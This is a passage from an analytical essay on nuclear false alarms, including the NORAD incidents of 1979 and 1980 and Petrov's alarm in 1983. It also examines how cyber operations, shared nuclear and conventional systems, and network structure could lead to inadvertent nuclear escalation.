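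The November display looked realistic, but data that bypassed NORAD showed it was false. The same check would have exposed a deliberate deception if the intruder had altered only NORAD's output. It might have missed one if the intruder had altered the data at the sensors, or at a hub that processed reports from several of them. The bypass was also only partial. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and one type of radar, Pave Paws, fed all four main command posts directly, while data from every other sensor went through NORAD first.

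The next alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. When asked, NORAD said it had no sign of any launch. The Strategic Air Command screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched ones.

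A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages to confirm that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s, so that the messages appeared to report incoming missiles. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

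Brown told Carter that the command centres recognised the error within two to three minutes, but an airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false data went out again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

Officers gave three reasons for dismissing the June data. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and command posts were seeing different numbers. A competent deceiver would show every command post the same plausible attack, so only the lack of sensor detections would remain as a reason to dismiss the data.

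The repairs made the warning system rely even more on its sensors. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of the line test. According to a military history released by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to raise the readiness of their forces on computer-generated warnings unless data direct from the sensors confirmed them. This order was a sensible response to a faulty chip, but it also increased the risk of missing a real attack, since an enemy who could blind the sensors would now have more time before the bombers started their engines.

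Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come first, but left the question open. They praised the controllers for recognising the errors but noted "an air of confusion" afterwards. An intruder might benefit from sending several false alarms even if nobody believed them, because the staff could be busy looking for a faulty chip when the real warning arrived.

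### Sunlight, a research rocket and fifty missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the early-warning bunker south of Moscow. The alarm came six weeks before Able Archer, during what *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes as a period of high political tension. RFE/RL reports that sunlight reflected from cloud tops had triggered the false alarm, and that a program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

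Petrov decided that the alarm was false. His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that an American first strike would have used a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites. The ground radars, which should have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. The doubt therefore lasted minutes, and Petrov, who later said "I had a funny feeling in my gut," resolved much of it by judgement rather than evidence.

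A deliberate deceiver could have defeated the main check by showing more missiles. Distrust of the satellites would still have protected against a false alarm, but it would have been a mistake in a real attack. The remaining check was the radars. With the numbers used earlier, the chance of attack is about 0.5% when one sensor gives an alarm and the other stays quiet. It rises to about 3% if a real attacker would blind the quiet sensor 30% of the time.

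It is doubtful that Petrov saved the world. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) points out that this popular account assumes a Soviet policy of launch on warning, whereas the Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Still, an alarm passed up the chain that night would have reached leaders who could act fast. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that at its peak the Soviet arsenal had thousands of warheads on alert and ready for use at short notice.

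In January 1995, a team launched an American-Norwegian research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russia's early-warning system detected the launch, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the Russian nuclear briefcase for the first time, until he had confirmation that there was no attack. Cimbala describes the incident briefly, relying on a 1999 book by Peter Vincent Pry, and does not say how long the doubt lasted or what provided the confirmation.

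Whatever the Russians relied on, they could have confirmed that the research rocket was not a weapon by waiting to see whether it struck a target, a check that an intruder would find very hard to fake. But this check works only after a missile would have landed, and a government that plans to launch on warning has to decide before then.

The last incident, in October 2010, was a loss of control rather than a false warning. The US Air Force lost contact with 50 intercontinental missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Futter, 2016), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, attributes the failure to a dislodged circuit card. Officials briefed President Obama and said they had no reason to suspect sabotage. According to *Can You Hack a Nuke?* (Heeley), they also said that backup systems could still have launched the missiles. Some 400 other land-based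 missiles were unaffected.

Finding a hardware fault is only partly reassuring, because a skilled intruder would want the damage to look like one. Futter quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann: "If an event can happen accidentally, it often could be caused intentionally." The backup launch systems protected against the consequences of either cause, provided the same intruder had not reached them. But the outage lasted 45 minutes, longer than a missile from Russia would need to reach Wyoming. If the links had failed during a confrontation with Moscow, the President might have had to decide what the failure meant long before a technician could examine the card.

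### How crises degrade warning

Most of these checks worked on fairly quiet days. The command specialist Bruce Blair expected both kinds of error to become more common in a crisis because warning deteriorates at two levels. He wrote that a "fog of crisis" obscures *strategic warning*, which is intelligence that an opponent is preparing to attack, and a "fog of battle" obscures *tactical warning*, which is the sensors' report that an attack has begun.

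Cimbala partly attributes this to the way analysts and operators judge new reports against what they have learned is normal for an opponent's forces. In a crisis both sides raise their alert levels and move forces in unfamiliar ways, so nearly everything looks abnormal. Staff may mistake a precaution for preparation to attack, or overlook real preparation among the many precautions. NATO's Able Archer exercise raised this problem even though no one had tampered with a sensor.

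This makes a leader's estimate harder to correct than the table suggests. Suppose the crisis raises the prior to 1%, as before, but also makes the sensors worse, so that each detects 90% of attacks and gives false alarms 5% of the time. After one alarm, the chance of an attack is about 15%. A leader who allows for the greater danger but assumes the sensors are as reliable as in peacetime will put it at 49%.

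The table also quantifies Blair's objection that launch on warning cuts the assessment short. In its crisis column, a leader who decides after one alarm acts on a 49% chance that the attack is real. A few minutes later, the second sensor would have raised that chance to 99% or lowered it to about 5%. Waiting is so valuable because either result would largely settle whether the attack is real.

The pressure not to wait came partly from the war plans. The National Security Archive (2019) describes how American planners classed Soviet air defences, command centres and missile and air bases as "time urgent" targets, which they wanted to be able to strike as soon as warning arrived. Blair thought that once planners made launching under attack a standard option in the late 1970s, safeguards weakened, including the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

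Speed was also meant to protect both the missiles in their silos and the warning and command system. Hart and Goldwater stressed that submarine-launched missiles could destroy much of that system in the opening minutes of an attack, and Blair's argument does not remove that danger.

### Suspicion without evidence

In all five cases, something happened to start the doubt. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that suspicion of a cyberattack may not need such a trigger. A sophisticated attack on nuclear forces or their command systems might leave no trace until the victim tried to launch and couldn't. Acton concludes that a state that doubts its ability to detect such an attack could rationally suspect one without any sign of it, and that the opponent's reputation for skill might be enough to raise the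 suspicion.

The more skilled a government thinks an intruder is, the less it should be reassured by a search that finds nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has sabotaged its launch network, and its technicians search and find nothing. If they would find such sabotage nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%.

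Acton contrasts a suspected implant with a false missile warning, which is shown to be false when the supposed weapons fail to arrive. There is no equivalent moment at which a suspected implant would be disproved. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command whom Futter quotes, was confident that American nuclear systems had no "significant vulnerability" of a worrying kind, but conceded in another interview that "we don't know what we don't know".

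In a crisis, ordinary failures can feed this suspicion. Acton expects governments to assume the worst about ambiguous signs, and so to mistake a fault in an ageing component for an attack. The operators have a motive to agree, because a foreign attack would clear them of blame for the failure. If the card in Wyoming had come loose during a war scare, the people best placed to identify a maintenance problem might also have been responsible for the maintenance.

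This argument has a limit, because nuclear-armed states already live with the possibility of undetected sabotage and do not launch. If no event prompted the suspicion, a state has no reason to act on it today rather than next month. The suspicion becomes dangerous mainly when something else makes action seem urgent, such as a failing component or a rival's alert. A state can also reduce the suspicion by keeping some older or non-electronic means of sending orders, which Acton thinks some states may already have prepared.

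### What redundancy and scepticism have achieved

Defenders of warning systems can point to a good record. None of the five incidents led anyone to fire a weapon. In November 1979 and June 1980, independent paths from the sensors exposed the error within minutes. Brown concluded that people must remain part of the system and promised Carter that "human safeguards" would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war.

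Scepticism also worked in less famous cases, sometimes because officers had evidence against the alarm. In June 1978 a computer error at one American radar led to a seven-minute conference. Odom (1978) told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* that officers thought an attack very unlikely from the beginning, because that radar was one of the last in the warning sequence. Real missiles should have set off other sensors first. Comparing sensors is also a strong check against a deceiver, because a convincing false attack would have to appear on the right sensors in the right order and at the right times.

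Congress's auditors judged the false alarms more serious than the senators did. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) stated that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and in testimony four years later the GAO spoke of forces coming "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the senators were asking whether anyone had taken an irreversible step, and nobody had. The auditors were also concerned with the fighters, engines and command aircraft, which another government might have noticed and answered. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev did complain to Carter about the November alarm, but only after the press had reported it.

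The GAO reported that after the alarms NORAD spent $16 million on a separate site so that nobody would test software on the live system again. This dealt with those particular faults, but the GAO found that false reports were still occurring in 1985, when the computers at NORAD and other commands still did not process data identically.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, was more sceptical of official confidence. He argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrongly loaded tape and so avoided asking whether the command system's design was at fault. He also thought timing had helped, because nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation. Petrov's alarm partly answers Sagan, since it came at a tense time and still ended well, but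 it is a single case that rested on one officer's judgement.

Brown promised to catch every false alert, whatever its cause, but the staff had only caught accidental ones. A faulty chip sends random numbers, and sunlight on clouds does not look like a plausible war plan. An intruder who knew how officers had dismissed earlier alarms could try to avoid those clues, though falsifying several independent sensors in the right sequence would still be very difficult.

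The record also includes false alarms but no missed attacks, because no state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another. Decades of dismissed alarms are good evidence that trained people can recognise a false alarm, but not that they would notice a real attack if their screens showed no warning. The habit of doubting alarms, which served them well each time, might then lead them to doubt a real attack.

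## Cyber operations that are misread

Faults and sunlight, not intruders, caused the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. A state can also detect a real foreign cyber operation and misjudge what it is. In his essay on cyber warfare, Acton describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude that an opponent was attacking its nuclear deterrent. It could mistake espionage for an attack, find malware that had spread into its nuclear networks from conventional ones, or blame its opponent for a third party's operation. Acton considers these mistakes especially dangerous because whoever carried out the operation may have thought it fairly harmless.

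### Espionage taken for an attack

Every nuclear-armed state wants to know what its opponent's nuclear forces are doing, at least to learn early of preparations for a launch. Cyber espionage is well suited to this. A satellite in low orbit sees a missile base only briefly as it passes over, and no practical number of such satellites could watch one place all the time. An intruder in the opponent's command network might track its mobile launchers from hour to hour. This espionage causes escalation only if the target finds the intruder, cannot quickly tell whether the intruder's code can do damage, and fears enough for its deterrent to assume the worst.

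Suppose the United States and China are close to war over Taiwan. An American agency has entered the network that tracks China's mobile nuclear missiles, only to see whether China is preparing to fire them, and Chinese technicians find the code. The code might be able to block launch orders. Even if it can only copy data, those data include the missiles' positions, which the Americans would need in order to destroy them. China's leaders therefore order the launchers to move and the technicians to remove the code. Officials in Washington see on satellite images that missiles are leaving their bases, but they have just lost the source they could have used to find out why.

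A missile crew that hides from satellites under camouflage learns whether the camouflage worked only if an attack comes. But technicians who find an intruder in their network know that some of their defences have failed, and Acton thinks this knowledge could make a government fear that an attack is close.

How a government interprets a cyber intrusion depends on what it already fears. Leaders in Beijing and Moscow worry that the United States could disarm them, so they might read American code as sabotage or preparation for it. American leaders are more confident that their forces would survive, so they would be more likely to mistake Chinese or Russian spying for a prelude to nuclear use.

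Governments spy on each other constantly and know it. They have presumably found foreign code in sensitive military networks many times, and none has responded with nuclear weapons. In peacetime, an official who finds an intruder should suspect espionage first, because it is far more common than sabotage. In a crisis, the same official has to consider that the opponent may have a new motive for sabotage, and a wrong guess could do much more harm.

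It is also uncertain how far the target would assume the worst. Acton quotes three Russian experts, one of them a former general in the missile forces, who think Russia's isolated command systems are probably not vulnerable to cyberattack. But another Russian scholar said cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. Two Chinese specialists report that their colleagues are acutely aware of the risk to China's command system, so the argument seems stronger for China than for Russia.

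### Why the purpose takes so long to establish

A government that finds foreign code in its nuclear network will ask its technicians what the code is for. They have to work out everything it can do, including things it has not done yet. Even if they quickly establish that it can only copy files, they still have to find the weakness that let it in. Until they repair that weakness, the intruder could use it again to bring in something destructive.

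Weapons outside cyberspace seldom raise this problem. Some drones can both watch and strike, but a state that only wanted to watch an opponent's missiles would have an obvious reason to send unarmed drones. An intruder in a network has no comparable way to show that it can only watch.

Identifying the intruder also takes time. Acton cites research on attribution (establishing who carried out an operation) which finds that investigators' conclusions become more accurate and more confident the longer they work. A political crisis may not allow them that time.

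However, a government does not always need the answer before the crisis ends. If its forces still respond to test messages and the other side has not recently raised its alert level, it can keep investigating.

### Code that spreads too far

A state at war might decide to attack only its opponent's conventional networks. Its code could still reach nuclear ones because of a design flaw, a mistake in the operation or poor intelligence about how the networks connect.

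Planners can often estimate the chance that a bomb will miss a barracks and hit the clinic next door, but they have much less information for estimating the unintended effects of code. Their knowledge of the opponent's network is probably incomplete, and they usually cannot test the code on the real target, because the opponent might notice and repair the weakness. They can test it in a simulation, but the simulation's accuracy depends on their intelligence about the network.

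Acton also doubts that nuclear networks are well separated from other networks. Some nuclear-armed states, perhaps all, have not tried to isolate theirs. He adds that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can deliver either nuclear or conventional weapons, and that the networks for the two missions may meet at these delivery systems.

Suppose NATO and Russia are fighting a conventional war in the Baltic region, and NATO plants malicious code in software that Russia uses to plan conventional bomber missions. The same bombers have a nuclear role, and the code spreads to the network that supports that role, where a Russian officer finds it. NATO's leaders had ordered their forces to stay out of nuclear systems and do not know the code has spread, so nobody has prepared an explanation. When Moscow accuses them of targeting its nuclear systems, they sincerely deny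 it, but Moscow is unlikely to believe them.

Accidental damage to a nuclear network seems fairly unlikely, mainly because advanced code usually has to be written for one particular target and may do nothing elsewhere. Stuxnet, for example, reached many computers outside Natanz but was designed to cause damage only there. But the victim only has to find the code to misread it, and an officer who finds dormant code written for a bomber's systems has little reason to assume it is harmless. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how often code from a conventional operation would spread to a nuclear network.

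### Blaming the wrong state

During the Cold War, American strategists occasionally worried that China might fire nuclear weapons at one or both superpowers during a confrontation between them, hoping that each would blame the other. A nuclear war provoked by a third party is called a *catalytic war*. Acton calls the old fear absurd, because a war on that scale would have been terrible for China even as a bystander. But he thinks cyber operations make it plausible that a third party could provoke such a war unintentionally.

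China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to enter American nuclear networks in peacetime. Suppose North Korea left dormant code in an American warning system two years ago, and technicians find it during a confrontation with Russia. American officials feel they cannot wait for a full investigation and accuse Russia. The Russians know they did not plant the code and may see the accusation as an American pretext for war.

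The officials would be less sure if they considered when the intruder got in. Code can lie hidden for years, and technicians search harder during a crisis, so the date of the discovery is weak evidence of who was responsible. If each of the three states was at first equally likely to have planted the code, and the confrontation makes Russia twice as likely a culprit as either of the others, the chance that Russia did it rises only from one in three to one in two.

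In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that someone had broken into American military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said they "assumed" that Iraq was responsible. The culprits were teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the mistake did no known harm, but it shows how readily officials suspect the opponent they are already thinking about.

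Libicki's argument about the uses of doubt implies that officials who know they may be blaming the wrong state also have a reason to respond mildly. Acton accepts this but sees a competing pressure to respond more forcefully. A Chinese strike meant to start a catalytic war during the Cold War would have been small, whereas an intrusion today could look like the start of an attempt to destroy a whole nuclear force. He leaves open which effect would be stronger.

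Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, thinks a third party might also provoke such a war on purpose. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. The Israeli defence ministry said the story was false, and the dispute did not escalate. The exchange was far from a launch order, and two calm governments can correct a false story within hours. Sabotaging a warning system would be much harder than publishing a false story. Johnson thinks less sophisticated groups probably could not do it, though he expects AI to make it easier.

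### Systems that serve two kinds of war

An opponent with purely conventional aims may have good reason to attack equipment that also serves nuclear forces. *Entanglement* is the sharing of sensors, networks or weapons between nuclear and conventional missions. *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) argues that entanglement is growing, and *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives examples from the three largest nuclear powers. The reasons in the last column of the table come partly from these papers and partly from inferences based on what each system does.

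| Shared system | Nuclear role | Conventional role | Why attack it in a conventional war |
|---|---|---|---|
| American early-warning satellites and radars | Detect a nuclear attack | Alert defences against conventional missiles | To get conventional missiles past the defences |
| American communications satellites | Carry nuclear orders | Carry other military messages | To disrupt operations on the battlefield |
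| Russian early-warning radars | Detect a nuclear attack | Track objects in space | To protect satellites that Russia might attack |
| Chinese air-defence radars | Protect nuclear forces | Protect conventional forces | To let aircraft reach conventional targets |
| China's DF-26 missile | Carries a nuclear warhead | Carries a conventional warhead | To stop conventional missile strikes |

Acton calls strikes of this kind *incidental attacks*, because the damage to the nuclear mission is incidental to their purpose. Military plans make them more likely. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) explains that NATO keeps only limited forces in the Baltic states and relies on rapid reinforcement. If Russia invaded, the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command networks, to give the reinforcements time to arrive.

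Russian or Chinese leaders who suffered such strikes might think the United States was preparing to destroy their nuclear forces. American leaders, who do not expect to be disarmed, could make a different mistake, which Acton calls *misinterpreted warning*. If American defences were shooting down Russia's conventional missiles over Europe, Russia might attack the warning satellites that help those defences. The same satellites help to defend the United States, so officials in Washington might conclude that Russia was preparing a small nuclear strike on American territory.

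American leaders could also feel pressure to act even if they didn't expect a nuclear attack soon. Their strategy includes *damage limitation*, which means destroying as many of an opponent's nuclear weapons as possible and intercepting some of the rest. Finding mobile missiles and directing interceptors takes elaborate sensors and communications. If China began to disable these during a conventional war, American leaders might fear that damage limitation would be impossible by the time the war turned nuclear, and that they had to act while they still could. Acton calls the period when damage limitation is still possible the *damage-limitation window*.

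He does not expect any of these mistakes to lead directly to a nuclear launch. The victim would more likely issue nuclear threats, disperse its mobile missiles or attack the weapons doing the damage. These responses are dangerous mainly because the other side could misread them in turn. For instance, American strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside China would end any earlier effort to keep the war away from the Chinese interior.

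Some evidence suggests that states can absorb such attacks. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, a 2026 analysis by the arms-control researcher Wilfred Wan. Many of Russia's bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Wan warns that the result could have been catastrophic if Moscow had seen the operation as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. Yet Russia did not use nuclear weapons, although Western states were arming Ukraine and Moscow had reason to suspect their involvement. The attack left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched, so its leaders had no reason to think they were about to lose the ability to retaliate. An attack on command networks might have made them doubt that ability.

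Entanglement has increased in some places and decreased in others since 2018. That year, Acton complained that the United States, which once had two satellite systems for sending nuclear orders, would soon have only one. The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War* quotes him and adds that the United States had also closed one of its two radio networks for reaching missile submarines. The United States has since decided to separate its nuclear satellite communications from its conventional ones.

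Acton warned in 2019 that American strikes on warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces would become more dangerous if China shifted towards launching nuclear weapons before an attack landed. China has since been acquiring that option. Acton also expected conventional hypersonic missiles to give warning satellites a new conventional role, because the satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of some of these missiles.

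### The dispute over China

The American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has made the most detailed case that a conventional war could turn nuclear in this way. *Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge 2017) considers American attacks on Chinese missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems. Such attacks would weaken China's ability to retaliate, and in wartime China's leaders would tend to view the damage pessimistically. They might reasonably fear that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, or preparing to do so with nuclear ones. A limited nuclear strike could then seem their least bad option.

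Talmadge uses submarines as one example in a later essay, which the London-based magazine Al Majalla has reprinted as *Beijing's Nuclear Option*. China could use conventionally armed submarines to blockade Taiwan's harbours, and the United States would hunt them. China also has submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and Acton and colleagues point out that Chinese commanders might be unable to tell which kind the Americans were hunting. Talmadge thinks that if the United States fought as it has in its wars since about 1990, damage to China's nuclear capabilities would be "all but guaranteed".

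Other specialists disagree. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, an article in International Security, examines use-or-lose pressure, unauthorised or accidental use, and damage limitation, and rates the risk of a major war turning nuclear inadvertently as "extremely low". A reply to Talmadge published by Arcanum, a private intelligence company, puts the odds of her scenario "somewhere between nil and zero". It argues that Talmadge wrongly assumes the United States would begin with a full-scale air and missile assault on the Chinese mainland, when the war would be a maritime campaign.

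The maritime objection matters because most of Talmadge's argument depends on how widely the United States would attack. If American forces stayed at sea and did not attack the mainland, they would threaten fewer Chinese nuclear systems. The objection is weaker for cyber operations, because a war that looked limited to the sea could still reach the networks that Chinese leaders care about most. A president who refused to bomb a command centre in mainland China might still let an agency disrupt its computers, because nobody would die and China might not notice. Acton thinks officials may authorise cyberattacks more readily than other attacks because cyberattacks are easier to conceal.

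Acton and his two Chinese co-authors add that few people in China or Russia regard inadvertent escalation as a serious danger. Leaders who think it unlikely do less in peacetime to prevent it, and in wartime they are more likely to interpret an ambiguous event as a deliberate attack. China also has a reason to keep its nuclear and conventional missiles mixed, because the United States may hesitate to attack the conventional ones if it could hit nuclear ones by mistake.

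### Viasat and commercial satellites

Just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The European Union, Britain and the United States attributed the attack to Russia. It cut internet access and affected critical infrastructure across Ukraine, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. It also affected customers elsewhere in Europe. Thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote monitoring connection, although they kept running.

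The effects of the Viasat attack reached both Ukrainian users and German wind farms because they relied on the same service, KA-SAT. The code did not need to escape into an unrelated network, so the attack is better evidence for the danger of shared systems than for the danger of runaway code. As far as is publicly known, no state's nuclear forces depended on KA-SAT. If a NATO government had used it as a backup for nuclear messages, its officers would have lost that backup just as Russian troops were invading Ukraine.

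Some everyday American NC3 traffic already travels over commercial satellites. The current question is whether the new constellations of hundreds or thousands of small satellites in low orbit should carry the most important messages too. *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector* (Ayala Arboleda, 2026) reports that there are currently no plans for this, and that no satellite thought to carry launch orders or give early warning is now in low orbit. But Starlink, SpaceX's constellation, could be adapted as a backup.

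Spreading nuclear command and control across many satellites is attractive because the present system depends on a few large ones. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) opens with General Chance Saltzman, as head of the US Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if the system were spread across 400 of them. A constellation in another orbit, with different software, would also force an attacker to prepare a second operation. SpaceX can replace lost satellites cheaply, and Starlink has held up well against cyberattacks during the war in Ukraine, but Ayala Arboleda cautions that opponents may know of weaknesses they have chosen not to use yet.

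But Starlink is already a military target because armies use it in conventional wars. If it also carried nuclear orders, any attack on it would be an attack on NC3, whatever the attacker intended. The US government would also depend on a private owner. Ayala Arboleda cites reports that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, more than once cut off the Ukrainian military's access to Starlink for fear of Russian nuclear retaliation. The same fear might lead him to cut off access again if Starlink carried US nuclear orders.

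The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, accepts that a mixture of commercial, allied and government satellites helps most military missions, but doubts that it is best for nuclear command, control and communications. It advises the Department of Defense to work out how the mixture could meet the strict standards for nuclear systems before relying on it too heavily. If a commercial constellation such as Starlink were used only as a backup, losing it would leave the main route working. But an opponent's attack on it could still look like the first step of an attack on the rest of the system.

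### How the shape of a network matters

Acton and Talmadge are mainly concerned with whether nuclear and conventional forces share a system. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming research at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks the structure of the network also matters. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), she argues that this structure helps determine whether a cyber operation is more likely to lead to deliberate, inadvertent or accidental nuclear use.

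In network theory, a *node* is any point that sends, receives or processes information, and a *hub* is a node with many connections. A network of many small nodes with many routes between them, like the internet, can still work after losing a great many nodes at random, while one with a few large hubs and few routes between them fails after losing far fewer. Governments still build centralised networks because they are faster and easier to control, which matters for nuclear orders.

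In one of the four combinations Schneider considers, a network has a few large hubs that nuclear and conventional forces share. The main danger is then inadvertent escalation, because such a hub is a valuable target in a conventional war and losing it would also damage the nuclear mission.

If the few large hubs serve only nuclear forces, the main danger is deliberate escalation. An attacker can be fairly sure which network it is attacking and can expect a large, lasting effect, so it may be tempted to disable the hubs and then launch a nuclear first strike.

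The risk of accidental nuclear use is greatest when nuclear and conventional forces share a network of many small nodes. No single node is an especially valuable target, but the network is so complicated that damaging it can have effects neither the attacker nor the owner foresaw. A network of many small nodes that serves only nuclear forces is the most resilient to cyberattack, but also the least efficient and most expensive.

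Separating nuclear from conventional satellites, the usual remedy for entanglement, makes it less likely that an opponent will damage nuclear communications by mistake. But if the nuclear satellites remain few and large, they are a clearer target for an opponent that wants to attack them on purpose. Acton thinks both dedicated nuclear systems and large numbers of simpler ones have serious disadvantages, and he does not claim to know the best design.

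The four combinations are hypotheses that no one has tested against a nuclear crisis. A country can also fit several at once. Schneider describes the United States as having many sensors that serve both missions, a few shared centres that process their data, and very few command posts that can order a launch. Her theory is probably more useful for comparing parts of one system than for ranking whole countries.

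### Many sensors, few hubs

For most of the nuclear age, strategic warning depended on a few satellites that did little else, so losing even one or two was serious. Modern sensors are more numerous and varied, so an intruder who wanted to blind them all would usually need a different exploit and way in for each type. Software that compares the sensors' reports can also discard a false one, or fill a gap when a few sensors fail.

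Suppose ten sensors watch for an attack, an intruder has a 20% chance of disabling each one, and the network goes blind if it loses at least six. If the ten attempts are independent, the intruder blinds the network only about 0.6% of the time. But suppose all ten sensors send their data through one processing centre, which the intruder has a 5% chance of disabling. An attack on the centre is a quarter as likely to succeed as an attack on a single sensor, yet it is about eight times more likely to blind the network than attacking all ten sensors separately. The protection from having many sensors also disappears if all ten share one faulty component, because one successful attack might then disable them all.

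Processing centres have become more important because their computers can combine vast amounts of data from many sources. This is efficient and lets the centres keep working when some sensors fail, but Schneider notes that it also concentrates the data where an intruder could do the most harm. Because these centres usually serve both conventional and nuclear forces, they would be tempting targets even in a limited conventional war.

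During the false alarm of November 1979, officers caught the error at NORAD, a central hub, because some sensors also sent data directly to other command posts. These direct connections add expense and complexity, but they can reveal errors at a hub.

Shutting down a modern hub would still be difficult. Schneider expects an attack on a centre's electricity or cooling, for example, to have only a brief effect, because the centre should have backups. The few command posts that can order a launch are even harder to reach. Despite the low chance of success, she considers them among the most dangerous vulnerabilities because an intruder who did reach them would have a nearly perfect opportunity for a first strike.

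### Why trust in data matters most

Schneider nevertheless ranks attacks on trust in data as the most dangerous overall, because she thinks they are much more likely to succeed than attacks on command posts. An intruder only has to alter enough information to make the staff doubt the rest, and does not have to keep a centre shut or damage most of its sensors. When software combines thousands of reports in ways its operators do not fully understand, they may be unable to tell which conclusions a few false reports have affected, and may stop trusting any of the conclusions.

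The extra sensors and software that help a network survive physical damage can also make it easier to undermine confidence in the network, because they make it harder for a person to check. In 1980 officers could see that command posts were receiving different counts of incoming missiles. An officer who receives a single assessment from a program that has combined hundreds of sources cannot make such a simple comparison.

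Schneider expects the danger to come mostly from what governments do once they lose trust. They may put nuclear forces on alert or let lower commanders decide when to fire. After that, even a small fault in a communications link could lead to accidental use. Her account therefore depends on leaders noticing that something is wrong, loosening their control in response, and then suffering a further failure before they tighten it again.

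They may not respond that way. Schneider acknowledges that people have so far tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyber vulnerability. Her ranking is most persuasive when leaders doubt an all-clear or their own ability to order retaliation, because going on alert may then seem like the cautious choice.

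## Why a state might attack command networks early

A government might also attack an opponent's command network deliberately, before anyone has fired a nuclear weapon. It could be trying to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, blind the opponent's conventional forces or frighten its leaders into backing down. It might act early because it may lose its access to the network if it waits.

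### Limiting damage in a nuclear war

American strategy includes damage limitation, and Acton writes that Russian doctrine probably does too and that India may be moving toward it. Cyber espionage could help such a state find and destroy an opponent's mobile missiles, or intercept the missiles by learning their targets. A cyberattack could blind the opponent's early-warning system just before a strike, or delay the order to retaliate.

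The idea of attacking command networks early is older than cyber weapons. Paul Bracken, a professor of management and political science at Yale, recalls in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (2020) that many American wargames in the Cold War began with Soviet nuclear strikes on Washington and on the telephone and power networks. The imagined attacker wanted to make the American response "ragged", meaning smaller and badly coordinated, but did not expect to prevent it altogether. Fear of such an attack had some basis. In 1979 a Strategic Air Command task group called the country's warning and communications systems "fragile", according to a declassified history quoted in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016).

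Bracken thinks digital technology has since made a disarming attack more tempting. In *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War*, a 2017 essay for The Strategy Bridge, he argues that combining many sources of data makes the hunt for mobile missiles faster and cheaper. These missiles travel on trucks, which are easy to destroy once found and need regular contact with headquarters. An attacker could use conventional weapons against them, which its leaders might find easier to order than a nuclear first strike. Bracken compares the hunt to the way delivery companies track parcels, but this understates the difficulty, because missile crews, unlike delivery drivers, try to hide their location.

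### Blinding and coercing

According to Bracken, military planners expect to attack an enemy's communications in a war, but their plans don't account for the escalation that could follow. He also doubts that civilian leaders understand how far this targeting extends to nuclear communications. Leaders who don't understand this might approve an attack as conventional when its consequences would go beyond conventional war.

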